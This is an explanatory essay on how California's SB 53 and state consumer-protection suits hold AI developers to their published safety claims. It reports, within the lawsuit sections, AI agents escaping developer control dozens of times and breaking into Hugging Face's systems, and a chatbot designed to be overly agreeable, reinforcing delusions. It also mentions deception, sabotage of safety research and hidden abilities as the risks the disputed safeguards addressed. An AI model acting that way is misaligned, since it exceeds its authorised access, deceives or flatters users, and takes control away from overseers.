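The first public test of SB 53 came about a month after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the framework. The group argued that a model at this level needed special safeguards to keep it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

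OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework, but called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had said that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

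OpenAI's position depended on its reading of the framework and its assessment of the model. The Midas Project disputed both. It noted that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that the company should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

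OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so the public got no official interpretation of the framework at the time.

### Who decides what a promise means

An author can usually explain what they meant by a sentence. When many people draft a framework and several leaders approve it, they may have understood the same sentence differently and may have had no shared intention. If the company later explains what it intended, it may be accurately reporting what most of them thought or choosing the interpretation that permits the release.

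Some developers appoint an official to interpret their commitments, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Officer. This helps staff who need an answer before they can act. But the official's interpretation should not settle whether the company broke a promise to the public, because the company would then be judging its own case.

SB 53 does not make anyone the official interpreter of frameworks. In practice, the Attorney General has to interpret a framework when deciding whether to sue, and if there is a lawsuit, a judge makes the final interpretation. The judge may have little to base it on. In the Cruise case, the court could compare the company's claims about "Level 4" cars with an engineering standard that others had written, but a framework's terms may be defined only in the framework itself, or not at all.

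It seems fairest to ask what a reasonable outsider would have understood from the framework the day before the release. The company would get credit for limits it had published by then, but not for limits it announced with the product. If a sentence supported both readings, a small penalty or none would be appropriate, and the company should rewrite it.

California's law also requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days. This duty did not apply if OpenAI's explanation only clarified the old rule, but if the explanation narrowed the rule, a note in one model's safety report would not have been enough.

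### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Four months earlier, agents running on the company's experimental models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state still has to prove Bonta's allegations.

California Attorney General Bonta challenges OpenAI's published safety claims in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight, and that its safeguards included robust monitoring and secure test environments. Bonta calls these statements misleading because OpenAI allegedly did not follow its own policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

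Outsiders could hardly have checked these statements, because they describe safeguards inside the company. The California Attorney General can demand internal records, and his office announced such a demand at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But it allegedly answered the subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" about selected incidents.

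The difference between 80 and a few dozen doesn't show that OpenAI hid the rest, because one message might describe several incidents, and several messages might describe the same one. Bonta's more direct accusation is that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. In *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Smalley (2026) quotes the company as saying it had published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also said it would keep working with Bonta's office.

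The complaint's title page cites two older Californian laws, not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisances, roughly conduct that harms or endangers the community. SB 53 could still matter, because a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, and SB 53 expressly leaves other legal remedies in place.

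The older laws also let the state seek more than a fine, which is SB 53's only penalty for a false statement. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A court order could stop a company from repeating a claim it cannot support, which may matter more to readers than how much the company pays.

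At a press conference, Bonta said that "OpenAI is responsible" and that the people who create and operate such machines must accept responsibility for their actions (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). The complaint names two OpenAI entities but no individuals. It also lists 100 unnamed defendants, which lets the state add people or companies later.

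### Florida and eight other states

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe and had gone through adequate safety testing. It challenges, among other statements, OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission", as well as advertisements that showed ChatGPT doing complex tasks but did not disclose that it can make mistakes.

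Florida alleges that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's safety policies, chose which features went into production, and took part in or approved the deceptive conduct, so its case does not rely only on his position as chief executive. To prove these allegations, the state will need evidence of what Altman did. General reports about safety would probably not be enough, just as quarterly updates were not enough against Mary Barra in the Cruise case.

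The state also sued five OpenAI entities and described what each one does. It says, for example, that the foundation sets the safety mission and publishes the rules for how the models should behave, while OpenAI OpCo runs and sells ChatGPT. Suing all five makes it harder for one to avoid liability by arguing that another made the statement, as the management company did in *Janus*.

On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and endangering children. They allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice.

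In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built protections for different ages that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. The reply is a better defense against the accusation of carelessness than against the accusation of deception, because a company can have better safeguards than its rivals and still overstate them.

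### Laws that look at the reader

Under consumer-protection law, a court may not need to decide what anyone knew, because the test is a statement's effect on the people who receive it. In Florida, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. A court could apply this test to the claim "Our filters screen all chats" without finding out who wrote it.

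To collect a fine, Florida must also show that the violation was "willful", but carelessness can be enough, because the law counts a violation as willful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state could argue that the developer should have known about the unfiltered platform because its own engineer did. It would not have to prove that the engineer's knowledge and the executive's statement together amounted to a lie.

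These laws have limits too. They protect consumers, most of whom never read a system card, so a false sentence on page 140 may not have misled any of them. A state would have a stronger case if the company had repeated the claim in an advertisement or on its sign-up page. Pao and colleagues also point out that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery, meaning praise too vague for anyone to rely on. OpenAI could use this defense for "core to our mission", but it would hardly work for a specific claim such as "Our filters screen all chats".

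PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists fraudulent misrepresentation among Florida's claims against OpenAI, along with negligence and public nuisance. For the fraud claim, it will matter whether OpenAI's leaders knew their statements were false.

### Counting violations

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant the court finds responsible, and Florida is asking for up to $10,000 per violation. These amounts are far smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the total also depends on what the court counts as one violation.

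Suppose the false sentence about filters appears in four documents, stays online for 180 days and reaches a million customers. California sues two of the developer's entities under the Unfair Competition Law, or fines the developer once per violation under SB 53. The maximum penalties would be:

| What the court counts | Violations | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence, once | 1 | $1 million | $5,000 |
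| Each document | 4 | $4 million | $20,000 |
| Each day online | 180 | $180 million | $900,000 |
| Each customer | 1,000,000 | $1 trillion | $5 billion |

A judge would probably count violations of SB 53 by statement or by document, not by customer, since no court is likely to fine a company $1 trillion for a sentence. Counting by customer is more plausible under a consumer-protection law, because the company may have misled each customer, and it would make that older law the bigger threat. If two defendants each had 200 violations, at $2,500 per violation, the penalties could total $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A judge could still award far less.

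A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. A fine of $4 million would be 0.008% of its annual revenue, and a fine of $5 billion would be 10%. The EU's 3% limit would allow a fine of $1.5 billion without any need to count violations.

SB 53 is a weak deterrent even for the smallest company it can fine. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold. The $10 million in the earlier bill would have been about 2%. If the developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the state will discover a false claim and win the maximum fine, its expected fine is $100,000, which is probably less than the cost of employing someone to check its claims.

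The legal approach that eight states are using against OpenAI had already won $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had also agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. Those cases concerned social media, so they show how large the sums can become but not how a court would treat a claim in a system card.

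### Watchdogs, letters and investors

Public criticism can work much faster than a lawsuit. Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, the Midas Project's accusation led OpenAI to explain its interpretation to a journalist and concede that the framework was ambiguous. Any developer can now expect readers to compare its releases with its promises. But the Midas Project could not examine OpenAI's internal evidence about the model's autonomy or make the company change anything. Watchdogs are most effective when the contradiction is visible in public documents.

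The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which a coalition of attorneys general demanded more transparency from OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. The letter has more force because its signers can sue. But if Bonta is right that even subpoenas produced little, a letter alone would probably not have revealed how many incidents there were.

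Open letters by employees can later help show that a company had heard a warning. Florida's complaint cites *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 letter by Jacob Hilton and others, and California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of losing control of AI. Such letters are usually too general to prove that a particular statement about a safeguard was false.

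Investors can ask for evidence before investing in a company and sue if it misleads them. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in the US in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023. Once a developer lists its shares on a stock exchange, getting a safety claim wrong is riskier if the developer repeats the claim in its registration statement or in the reports its executives must certify.

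Investors mainly care about how a false claim affects the value of their shares. If a model's safety filters are off on one platform and this never becomes public, shareholders may lose nothing, even though the public faced a greater danger. They may even prefer that the company keep quiet, since a correction could lower the share price. Investor pressure is therefore most useful for claims that affect sales or the company's right to operate, and least useful for risks that fall mostly on other people.

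### Whether developers will say less

Developers' lawyers have good reason to recommend caution. Pao and colleagues advise companies to watch for words such as "all", "every" and "fully" in statements to investors, because they can turn a general message into a testable claim. They also say it is safer to use plain, nontechnical language that is harder to measure against a legal or industry definition. A company that took this advice too far would end up with wording as vague as that of a signatory who fears punishment.

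The same lawyers advise companies to document the factual basis for each claim before making it, which would be much better for readers. A drafter who looked for evidence that the filters screen all chats might discover the unfiltered platform, and could then make the sentence more accurate by deleting "all" or, better still, by adding the exception.

Candour about past failures may be at greater risk than precise wording. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures about problems monitoring its internal agents. A lawyer at another developer could easily conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings, or not to look for them.

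The law requires developers to disclose some safety information. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators by the time it releases a new frontier model. If it redacts anything, it must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. Consumer-protection law also covers misleading omissions, so removing an inconvenient exception from a card does not necessarily reduce the developer's legal risk.

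These duties leave companies a lot of room to be vague. The Assembly committee noted that SB 53 does not set particular standards for the disclosures. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. Companies therefore still have an incentive to promise little.

An attorney general could reduce this problem by announcing that the state will seek little or no penalty when a developer made reasonable checks, found its own error and corrected it promptly. SB 53 allows this because the fine depends on the severity of the violation. A developer that learned about the unfiltered platform from its engineer would then have a strong reason to correct the card that week.
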